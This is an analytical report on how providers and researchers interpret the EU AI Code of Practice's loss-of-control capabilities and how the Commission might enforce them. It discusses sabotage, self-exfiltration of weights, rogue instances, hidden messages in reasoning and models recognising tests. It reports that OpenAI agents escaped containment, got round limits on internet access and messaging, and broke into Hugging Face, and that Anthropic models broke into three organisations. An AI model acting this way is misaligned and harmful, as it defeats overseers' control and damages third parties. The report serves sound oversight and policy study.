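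The comparison has a weakness, because the version without signs of a test is still an artificial task that an evaluator wrote. A model that recognised both versions as tests would behave the same way in each, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it couldn't recognise tests. Tasks taken from real customer work would reduce this risk, provided the customers agreed and the evaluator could reproduce their systems closely enough.

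## How providers and researchers have defined the terms in practice

Companies and researchers increasingly measure autonomy by how long a task would take a skilled person, though they disagree about the threshold. They have not agreed on what the other three terms mean. Anthropic's policies use terms that the Code doesn't, Google tests something close to self-reasoning under another name, and one research team that applied the Code's list to existing tests described self-replication in two ways in one paper.

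### What signatories publish

The AI Office can see a signatory's full Framework and Model Reports, but the public depends on the summaries published under Measure 10.2. In that measure, Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to publish summaries of both documents as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report only has to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, so a company could comply without disclosing what its self-replication test involved.

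It isn't clear that any company has yet published a document labelled as a Measure 10.2 summary. Failing to publish one wouldn't in itself be a breach, because the duty is conditional and has an exception for "similarly safe or safer" models. Companies do publish safety policies under their own titles, often written for other purposes.

Anthropic has a voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's release announcement, the second is for SB 53, a Californian AI transparency law that took effect in January 2026, "and other regulatory requirements". The Code is probably one of those requirements, although Anthropic didn't mention it in the announcement. Anthropic expects its voluntary policy to differ from legal requirements at times, so a definition in one document may not apply in the other.

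The Code's list of main risks seems to be spreading. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), in late 2025 Anthropic treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and autonomous AI research and development as the two most pressing catastrophic risks, and was evaluating cyber operations as an emerging risk. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic now describes the compliance framework as covering all four of the Code's specified risks (those weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and one of its own, sabotage. The announcement of the framework had not mentioned harmful manipulation, so the company may have added it with the Code in mind.

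The list of capabilities has had less visible influence. Anthropic's voluntary thresholds cover the production of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company lists "autonomous capabilities" separately, among other areas it studies, such as child safety and election integrity. Neither list includes planning, self-reasoning or self-replication.

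*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from company documents relevant to each Measure in the Code's third draft. It helps readers find out whether a company has a procedure for external evaluation, for example. It is less useful for finding out what a company means by "autonomy", because the four terms are listed in an appendix and have no Measure of their own.

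### Anthropic's and Google's own vocabulary

In a report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic (2025) used "sabotage" to mean a model's "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". "Autonomous" here means that the model, rather than a malicious person, is the main cause of the harm. A single command that takes one second could qualify. Point (5) of the Code instead concerns the ability to finish substantial work unaided.

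Anthropic also distinguished sabotage from loss of control, which it expected to result from sabotage but to cover a somewhat narrower set of catastrophes. For example, if a model secretly plants a flaw in its successor, that is sabotage even if the operators can still switch both models off. Whether it is also loss of control under the Code depends on whether the operators can still "reliably direct" a model that has deceived them.

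Thresholds stated as numbers can still be ambiguous, as Anthropic's policy shows. The policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI research at compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers found the wording unclear, and five weeks later Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity.

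Those two thresholds could be far apart. If a company doubles its researchers' output but gets no additional chips for their experiments, its models will probably improve less than twice as fast.

Anthropic's first policy specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, but the company later used different ones. In October 2024 it acknowledged that, on one interpretation, it should have amended the policy first. It thought the new tasks were a better test of the same benchmark, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and it may well be right. But the company interpreted its own ambiguous rule and told the public afterwards. A signatory to the Code could do the same with the four terms unless the AI Office looked closely at its Model Report.

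By February 2026, the difficulty lay in the evidence rather than the wording. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned fully automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, in the spirit of what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a vague boundary, because a company that accepts the stricter duty in doubtful cases has less to gain from arguing about the definition.

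Google has gone further with self-reasoning, which it calls situational awareness. The AI Office can examine its definition, capability level and eleven test challenges, though an official would have to decide whether they cover point (8). They fit the part about a model's implementation and environment well, but don't obviously require the model to recognise an evaluation.

Even a measurable threshold does little good if a model can cross it without changing what the company does. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that xAI had a threshold for loss of control, but that its safeguards against that risk did not correspond to it. The safeguards xAI had put in place for Grok 4 were mainly against biological and chemical weapons.

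### What companies report about elicitation

The Future of Life Institute took one model from each of eight developers and compared what the developers had reported about elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers had reported no elicitation measures.

xAI signed the safety chapter, so signing does not guarantee disclosure. However, xAI released Grok 4 a few weeks before the Act's duties began to apply.

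Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did report measures, in varying detail. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at some hacking challenges. It also mentioned custom training and prompting but did not specify which evaluations used them. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 attempts at its tests for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. For machine-learning research, it reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours.

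Both budgets come to about 32 hours of work, but they are not equivalent tests of long-horizon planning, because a model that loses track of its goal after an hour would fail only in the longer runs. A company that reported "32 hours of testing" would leave out the length of each run, which is what matters for point (7).

The comparison groups its measures under cyber offence, dangerous weapons, alignment, AI self-improvement, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment. None is listed under autonomy, planning, self-reasoning or self-replication, though some of the tests probably bear on these four terms. For example, Google's tests for deceptive alignment are likely the same sort as its situational awareness challenges; both allowed 50 attempts. An official using the Code's list would still have to work out which test belonged to which entry.

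### METR's example framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer that wants to follow the Code. METR published one version in August and a longer one in November. It does not recommend the template as good policy, and in the November version it warns that it does not consider the template state-of-the-art or enough to make the risks acceptable. The template is still useful as a case because METR has as much experience as anyone in testing autonomous models and was trying to turn the Code's words into commitments.

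Both versions repeat the Code's description of loss of control almost word for word, including "self-reasoning" and "self-replication". Neither then defines them.

| Term in the Code | Does METR name it? | Does METR define it? | Is there a threshold? | Is there a suggested test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | Yes, as "autonomy" | No | Indirectly, through task length | Yes, several benchmarks of AI research work |
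| Long-horizon planning | Not among the capabilities, but the sabotage tier refers to "long-horizon projects" | No | Only as part of the same task length | Partly, a test of strategising against safeguards |
| Self-reasoning | Yes, but the list of capabilities has "self-awareness" instead | No | No | Yes, the Situational Awareness Dataset and Google's tests |
| Self-replication | Yes | No | No | Yes, RepliBench |

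The suggested tests are in the August version, where METR cautions that benchmark scores have no clear relationship to real-world harm.

METR's list of capabilities has eleven entries to the Code's fourteen, and long-horizon planning is among those missing. On a strict reading, the Code requires signatories to consider every listed capability, so a company that copied METR's list would omit some it had to consider. METR was probably condensing the list and had no view on the legal question. But it evidently takes long-horizon planning seriously, since it says under its sabotage tier that sabotage probably requires high reliability on long-horizon projects.

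The template has two tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the first, for AI research, if it more than doubles the speed of machine-learning researchers or completes half of a set of realistic machine-learning projects. The template set the length of these projects at 8 hours of expert work in August and 40 hours in November.

METR's standard estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 was 11.3 hours. If software tasks are a fair stand-in for machine-learning projects, a signatory that had copied the August version's 8-hour threshold would have to treat that model as exceeding it, but one that had copied the November version's 40-hour threshold would not.

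In a footnote, METR defines the alternative condition as the gain in development speed that a company would get if all its researchers worked twice as fast. This is close to the interpretation that Anthropic later ruled out for its own threshold. The two organisations could therefore both say that a model "doubles" AI research and mean different amounts of progress.

The second tier covers sabotage, such as undermining security so that the model can steal its own weights, or setting up "persistent rogue internal instances" with access to a lot of computing power. In August this tier had no number. In November METR added six conditions, any one of which is enough:

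- The model has an 80 per cent time horizon of more than eight hours on software tasks that require a lot of context.
- It gains much more from extra computing time than the systems of August 2025 did.
- New tools or designs make its reasoning hard to monitor, or let its instances coordinate better.
- There are signs that its written reasoning contains hidden messages, or that its training encouraged it to hide them.
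- It has extreme or superhuman ability in a relevant narrow field, such as hacking or persuasion.
- There is evidence that time horizons no longer predict what models can do autonomously.

The tier's threshold of eight hours at an 80 per cent success rate was almost 18 times the 27 minutes that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month.

Under the last condition in METR's template, a model belongs in the higher tier if the measure itself fails. This is a useful safeguard because, with most thresholds, a company whose measure fails can claim that nothing shows its model has crossed the threshold. The AI Office could ask signatories to include a similar clause for self-reasoning, where a model that recognises its tests might make the scores meaningless.

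The template sets no separate threshold for self-replication, so a company that followed it would not have to define what counts as a copy. A rogue instance with its own computing power comes close to the stricter definitions of self-replication, but METR treats it as something a saboteur might achieve, alongside corrupting safety research.

### How one research team applied the Code's list

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the Code's list existing benchmarks cover. They chose five benchmarks from those cited by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google in their public documents, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, of which 115,700 come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions.

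A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities the question tested. To check these labels, five researchers labelled 597 questions by hand. The model's agreement with the researchers on capabilities had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The model labelled no questions as being about self-replication, evading human oversight or automated AI research. It assigned 11,696 labels for the other capabilities, equal to about 6 per cent of the number of questions. Most of those labels were for handling images or sound. Prandi and colleagues consider these misleading because many of the questions only describe a picture in words.

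The counts depend on what each term means. Prandi and colleagues wrote a one-line description of each capability for readers of the paper and another, shorter one for the model:

| Term in the Code | Description in the paper | Description given to the model | Questions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | "Ability to operate independently, make decisions, or pursue goals without human oversight" | "Independent decision-making without human input" | 5 |
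| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | "Capacity for complex multi-step reasoning and strategic thinking" | "Long-term strategies, forecasting" | 851 |
| Self-reasoning | "Ability to reflect on and reason about its own processes, knowledge, or limitations" | "Reasoning about own existence/evaluation" | 11 |
| Self-replication, with self-improvement and modifying its environment | "Capability to alter its own code or create copies" | "Altering own code or behavior" | 0 |

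The paper's description of planning does not mention a long horizon. It refers to complex multi-step reasoning, which any hard maths problem requires, so nearly every current model would have the capability. The instructions to the model do mention the long term, but the model still applied the label generously. Prandi and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which the player pushes a boulder across an eight-by-eight grid. The model labelled it as long-horizon planning, though the solution has only sixteen moves.

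The puzzle might partly fit Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 description of long-horizon planning, which includes "many interdependent steps" as well as long periods. But sixteen moves on a small grid, with no opponent and no surprises, are very different from the dangers the Code addresses.

For self-reasoning, the paper's description leaves out the model's environment and its ability to know about evaluations, which are the parts that matter most for safety testing. The instructions to the model do include evaluation, but they also add "existence", a word that is not in the Code. All eleven questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Prandi and colleagues value it for testing whether a model knows what it doesn't know. Google's eleven tests in this area cover tasks such as finding and changing a restrictive setting, so a model could do well on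 one set and fail the other completely.

For self-replication, the paper mentions copies, but the instructions call the category "self-modification" and never mention copying. The count of zero therefore doesn't strictly show that the model looked for self-replication and found none. The result is still almost certainly right, because exam questions and tests for social bias are unlikely to involve a model setting itself up on a server.

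To resolve ambiguities before they began, the five researchers in Prandi and colleagues' study spent two hours labelling twenty questions together, and they discussed their disagreements afterwards. They told the language model to follow the Code's "definitions", but the Code does not define these four terms. The researchers, all specialists and some with knowledge of EU law, had to supply their own definitions and ended up with two versions. A provider's compliance team would also have to supply definitions, and would have a commercial interest in which ones it chose.

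The kappa of 0.75 is weak evidence that people agree about these terms, because it comes almost entirely from agreement about other capabilities. If the questions sampled from each benchmark were typical of that benchmark, the model's counts imply that the 597 questions included about six on planning and probably none on autonomy or self-reasoning.

The choice of benchmarks also limits the results. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding and mathematics because they saw little direct relevance to safety. But their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both cite SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults and is much closer to autonomous work than any exam question. The collection also contains no tests of agents. The count of five questions on autonomy out of almost 195,000 therefore describes only question-and-answer benchmarks, and it would look very different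 if it included METR's tasks or RepliBench.

The researchers acknowledge that other tests exist, including confidential ones by outside evaluators, but they also write that there are "no established methods or early warning systems" for self-replication and automated AI research. That claim was too strong even in August 2025, because METR's template from that month lists public tests for both. The researchers' narrower conclusion, that a provider can't meet the Code by reporting scores on popular benchmarks, is sound.

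The researchers counted only 844 questions, or 0.4 per cent of the collection, under loss of control. Most of these are about misalignment, and many of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. The Code doesn't specify in any detail which capabilities go with which risk, so the researchers made their own list for each. They put autonomy under loss of control and left planning out of all four risks. Including planning would have roughly doubled the loss-of-control figure, to as many as 1,695 questions from the same collection.

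### Whether the meanings are converging

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has published outside advice on how to test for the Code's main risks. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) describes testing for cyber offence as quite mature and testing for loss of control as still in its early stages. The only measure of loss of control he names is METR's time horizon. His study is based on the Code's third draft and does not represent the Commission's position.

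Anthropic's older benchmark of two to eight hours of expert work, METR's tiers and Vanschoren's study all measure autonomy by how long the work would take a person. This convergence makes the term more usable, and the AI Office could reasonably ask a provider with a different measure to explain its choice. However, two of the three cases trace back to METR, so the agreement shows METR's influence more than independent experts reaching the same view. The agreement also doesn't extend to the numbers, since METR itself has used 8 hours and 40 hours at the same success rate within three months.

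Because the time horizon is so popular, the other terms can go unmeasured or lose their separate meaning. Someone who followed Vanschoren's survey would test for loss of control by measuring autonomy, and would not learn whether the model can copy itself or recognise a test. METR's template already merges planning with autonomy, since its only threshold for planning is task length.

Self-reasoning has better prospects because Google and METR both point to concrete tests that other providers could copy. These tests measure what a model can find out about its situation and how it can use that information. The tests of self-knowledge that Prandi and colleagues counted measure something different, but no provider seems to rely on them to assess self-reasoning.

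Definitions of self-replication show little sign of converging. METR's template adds rogue instances, without setting a threshold, to the competing definitions already in use, and Prandi and colleagues add models that alter their own code.

To address the "lack of common standards and open frameworks", Vanschoren proposes a standing group of experts from several fields that would approve, update and retire benchmarks, perhaps every six months. He also wants every general-purpose model to get a cheap first screening, with expensive tests reserved for the more capable ones. For loss of control, he suggests the screening might use simulated chats with users. These could reveal a manipulative model, but they can't show whether a model can set up a working copy of itself on another machine, so the group would need practical tests for self-replication from the start.

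The AI Office can compare providers' definitions better than any outside researcher, because the Model Reports it receives include the tasks and scoring methods. It could publish the range of definitions without naming companies or revealing test questions. A provider whose self-replication test was much easier than the others would then know that the Office was aware of the difference.

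## Whether the wording would hold in an enforcement case

The four terms would probably survive a legal challenge, mainly because the Commission can't fine a provider for misreading them. They appear in Appendix 1.3.1 of a voluntary code, and the Commission can fine a provider only for breaching the AI Act. In a dispute, the terms would serve as evidence of what a careful provider should have examined. The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face suggests that other legal questions are harder, such as whether the Act covers a model that a provider is still testing.

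### What the Commission can fine

Article 101 of the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act's relevant provisions. For loss of control, the main provision is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources", and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

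A provider also risks a fine if it ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses the AI Office access to a model or disobeys an order to reduce a risk. The definitions of the four terms could matter here too. For example, if the AI Office asks whether a model can self-replicate, and the provider answers "no" because the model failed to steal its own weights, that answer might be misleading even if the provider's definition is defensible. The provider would be much safer if it described the test it based the answer on.

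Because the fine is for breaching the Act, a company's lawyers would have to argue that Article 55 is too vague, not that "long-horizon planning" is. This helps the Commission only partly, since "systemic risk" and "state of the art" aren't very exact either. But rather than knowing exactly when planning becomes long-horizon, the company only has to be able to foresee that the AI Office may find a risk assessment inadequate if it doesn't seriously examine planning. Even a loosely worded list gives more warning of that than no list.

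The terms could still affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments in a code of practice when it sets the amount. A signatory would have a good argument for a lower fine if it had examined self-replication carefully, even if its conclusion was debatable, but not if it had skipped a capability it had committed to consider.

### How much precision EU courts require

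The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly upheld penalties attached to vague terms. In *Intertanko* (C-308/06, 2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that required member states to penalise pollution caused by "serious negligence", which the directive didn't define. The Court held that a rule is clear enough if people can tell from its wording, and if necessary from the courts' interpretation, what conduct will make them liable. It noted that every national legal system already used the concept of negligence, and it interpreted serious negligence as an obvious breach of a duty of care that the person should and could have observed, given their knowledge, abilities and situation.

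This reasoning is hard to apply to the four terms, because no national legal system has an established concept of self-replication by an AI model. It is more useful for interpreting "negligently" in Article 101, since a standard that depends on knowledge and ability is demanding for a frontier developer. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the 2023 paper that described self-proliferation and situational awareness, so those companies would struggle to claim that the ideas were unfamiliar.

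*AC-Treuhand* (C-194/14 P, 2015) is a closer parallel, because the Commission had fined a company directly. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, helped organise two cartels among makers of plastic additives but sold no additives. It argued that nobody could have foreseen that the ban on anti-competitive agreements covered a consultant. The Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, sided with the company.

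The Court held that how foreseeable a rule must be depends on its content, its field, and the number and status of the people it addresses. It expects professionals, who are used to proceeding with caution, to take special care in judging the risks of what they do, with legal advice if necessary. This weakens a company's defence that it found the Code unclear, because the safety chapter addresses perhaps 5 to 15 well-advised developers. But the Court also relied on its earlier case law, which had interpreted "agreement" broadly for decades, and there is no comparable case law on Article 55.

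*Rosneft* (C-72/15, 2017) makes the lack of case law less of an obstacle. The Russian oil company argued that parts of the EU's 2014 sanctions were too unclear to support criminal penalties in the United Kingdom. The Court held that legislators may use general categories instead of exhaustive lists, and that a member state may impose penalties before the Court has clarified the terms. It also ruled that "financial assistance" did not include a bank merely processing a payment, so the limits of the phrase became clear only after the penalties were in place.

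Any later interpretation must have been reasonably foreseeable when the company acted. A company would therefore have little chance of showing that a term is too vague for any use at all. It would have a better chance of showing that the AI Office had adopted an unforeseeable interpretation, for example by deciding after the fact that planning counts as long-horizon only beyond three weeks.

### How each of the four terms would fare

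Of the four terms, self-replication is the most likely to hold up in enforcement, at least in clear cases. A provider whose model can start copies of itself that nobody can readily switch off could not plausibly claim surprise if the AI Office asked about it. Published definitions disagree on whether less demanding tasks count, such as setting up a copy from files the model was given. A fine in such a case would be much harder to defend if the provider had openly adopted one of the stricter definitions and explained why.

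Because the Act focuses on the frontier, the phrase "capabilities to operate autonomously" is narrow enough for a court to apply. A provider that relied on the strict ISO definition would repeat AC-Treuhand's mistake of relying on a reading that defeats the rule's purpose.

Long-horizon planning is a matter of degree, like "serious" negligence or "undue" delay, and courts regularly apply such terms. The term clearly covers a model that can pursue a goal for months but not one that loses track after ten minutes. For models in between, a fine might not hold up in court unless the AI Office had already stated its threshold.

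Self-reasoning is the weakest of the four terms. "Serious negligence" had an established legal meaning and "agreement" had decades of case law, but researchers have not settled on a meaning for "self-reasoning". Its first example, a model's ability to reason about itself, could cover almost any chatbot. The second, a model's ability to know it is being evaluated, would be much easier to defend because evaluators know the problem well. A fine based only on a failure to test whether a model can "reason about itself" would be the hardest to defend.

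### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but it had already been discussing compliance with providers for a year. It calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when they aren't enough. The dialogues could also settle questions of wording. Once the AI Office has told a company how it reads "long-horizon", that company can't claim surprise at that reading, though its competitors may know nothing about the conversation.

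Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. The date of 29 August given in a law-firm note on Mondaq is too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a step before a possible formal investigation.

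In one of the two sets of requests, the AI Office asked companies about copyright and transparency. Mondaq links the figure of more than 30 to these companies, which had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The other set covered safety and security, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. On 9 October, Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A company can answer that question without deciding what autonomy means.

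The Signatory Taskforce's fourth meeting, in July, also covered what companies must tell copyright holders about their web crawlers, according to Digital Magazin. Neither that discussion nor the guidance on monitoring and marginal risk clarifies what the four terms mean.

The AI Act's Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, may eventually provide definitions. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Samwald, Bengio and Anderljung, who helped to draft the Code, as members. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. On 23 November it was still discussing the scope of its initial work on loss of control and evaluations, so a provider writing a Model Report that month had to do so without its advice.

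### What the Hugging Face incident showed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models with their usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their closed test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded source code and other information. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but a more powerful unreleased model did most of the work.

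| Capability in the Code | What the agents did | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | Carried out an intrusion that OpenAI had not intended | Yes |
| Long-horizon planning | Completed a series of dependent steps against another company's defences | Yes, if many interdependent steps are enough; doubtful if "long" means days or weeks |
| Self-reasoning | Got past limits on their own internet access and on messages to other agents | Yes for reasoning about their environment; knowing about the evaluation would need separate evidence |
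| Self-replication | Took Hugging Face's source code, not their own weights | Not on this account |

An intrusion into a real company shows behaviour outside the laboratory, which a test may not reflect. It is less clear which model's ability it demonstrates, because several agents worked together and OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. A provider that tested each model alone might have found less ability than the group displayed.

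The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached a similar diagnosis in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It said the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. These correspond closely to the Code's propensities, capabilities and affordances, but Bengio co-chairs the panel, so the similarity is not independent support for the Code's scheme. The panel also uses one of the four terms when it defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an "autonomous" AI system, but it does not settle what "autonomous" means.

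### What the Commission did

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI also filed a formal incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, takes it to concern a German wiki that the company's agents had used as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* instead reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face and not about the wiki. Euractiv is the better source because it had followed the filings directly, and a Commission spokesperson had confirmed to it that OpenAI had sent no report on a further incident, involving the software registry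 RubyGems.

Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems in May and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the rest. Whether OpenAI had to report the episode depends on the meaning of "serious incident". The Act defines that term by outcomes such as death, serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but Euractiv still finds the threshold unclear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The first public dispute over wording has therefore been about a term the Act defines, not one of the Code's undefined terms.

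In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report. The Scientific Panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office wanted to know about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. A request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law, although press reports call this an investigation.

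### Whether the Act covers internal testing

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exception. The lawyers Constantin cites therefore say that the AI Office cannot act on what happens in a test.

A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

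That is a sensible policy but a strained reading of the text. A company places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and losing control of a model is not supplying it. Article 2(8) does make an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in.

The Commission has better arguments. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, and Recital 114 expects evaluations before a model's first release. The two sets of provisions are consistent if a provider's duties become enforceable only once the model is on the market, but then also cover how it assessed the model during development. On that reading, OpenAI would be accountable for the July incident if it later sold the unreleased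 model in the EU, but would have no duties under Article 55 for the model if it never released it.

Metz and Stone contrast GPT-5.6 Sol with the unreleased model, so OpenAI had presumably released it. If it was already on the EU market in July, the exclusion for activity before a model goes on the market would not apply to it, even during a test. OpenAI could still reply that the unreleased model did most of the damage.

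Timing is a further difficulty. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but Article 101, which provides for fines, took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the intrusion. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force when an offence was committed. A fine would therefore be easier to defend if it concerned something OpenAI did or failed to do after Article 101 took effect, such as leaving its risk assessment unchanged or giving the AI Office a misleading answer.

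### Acting without a definition of autonomy

The AI Office could build a case on inadequate assessment alone. OpenAI knew by late May that models in its tests had reached the open internet, and it has acknowledged that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hennis points out that the Code requires a signatory to reassess its Framework when serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. The Office could ask what OpenAI did with the May warning and whether its later assessments took account of it. OpenAI might have good answers, or might rely on the exclusion for testing, but neither defence would depend on what "autonomously" means.

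A definition matters more when nothing has gone wrong and the dispute is over what a thorough test showed. To fine a company for an inadequate assessment of self-replication in such a case, the AI Office would have to show that a careful provider should have known its definition was too narrow. The company could cite respectable research that uses the same narrow definition.

If a company's information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Office can appoint experts from the Scientific Panel and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order specific measures, such as a limit on how many instances an agent may start. If the company disobeys, the Commission can fine it for breaching an order that specified exactly what it had to do.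 The drawback is delay, since customers may already be using the model while the Office runs its tests.
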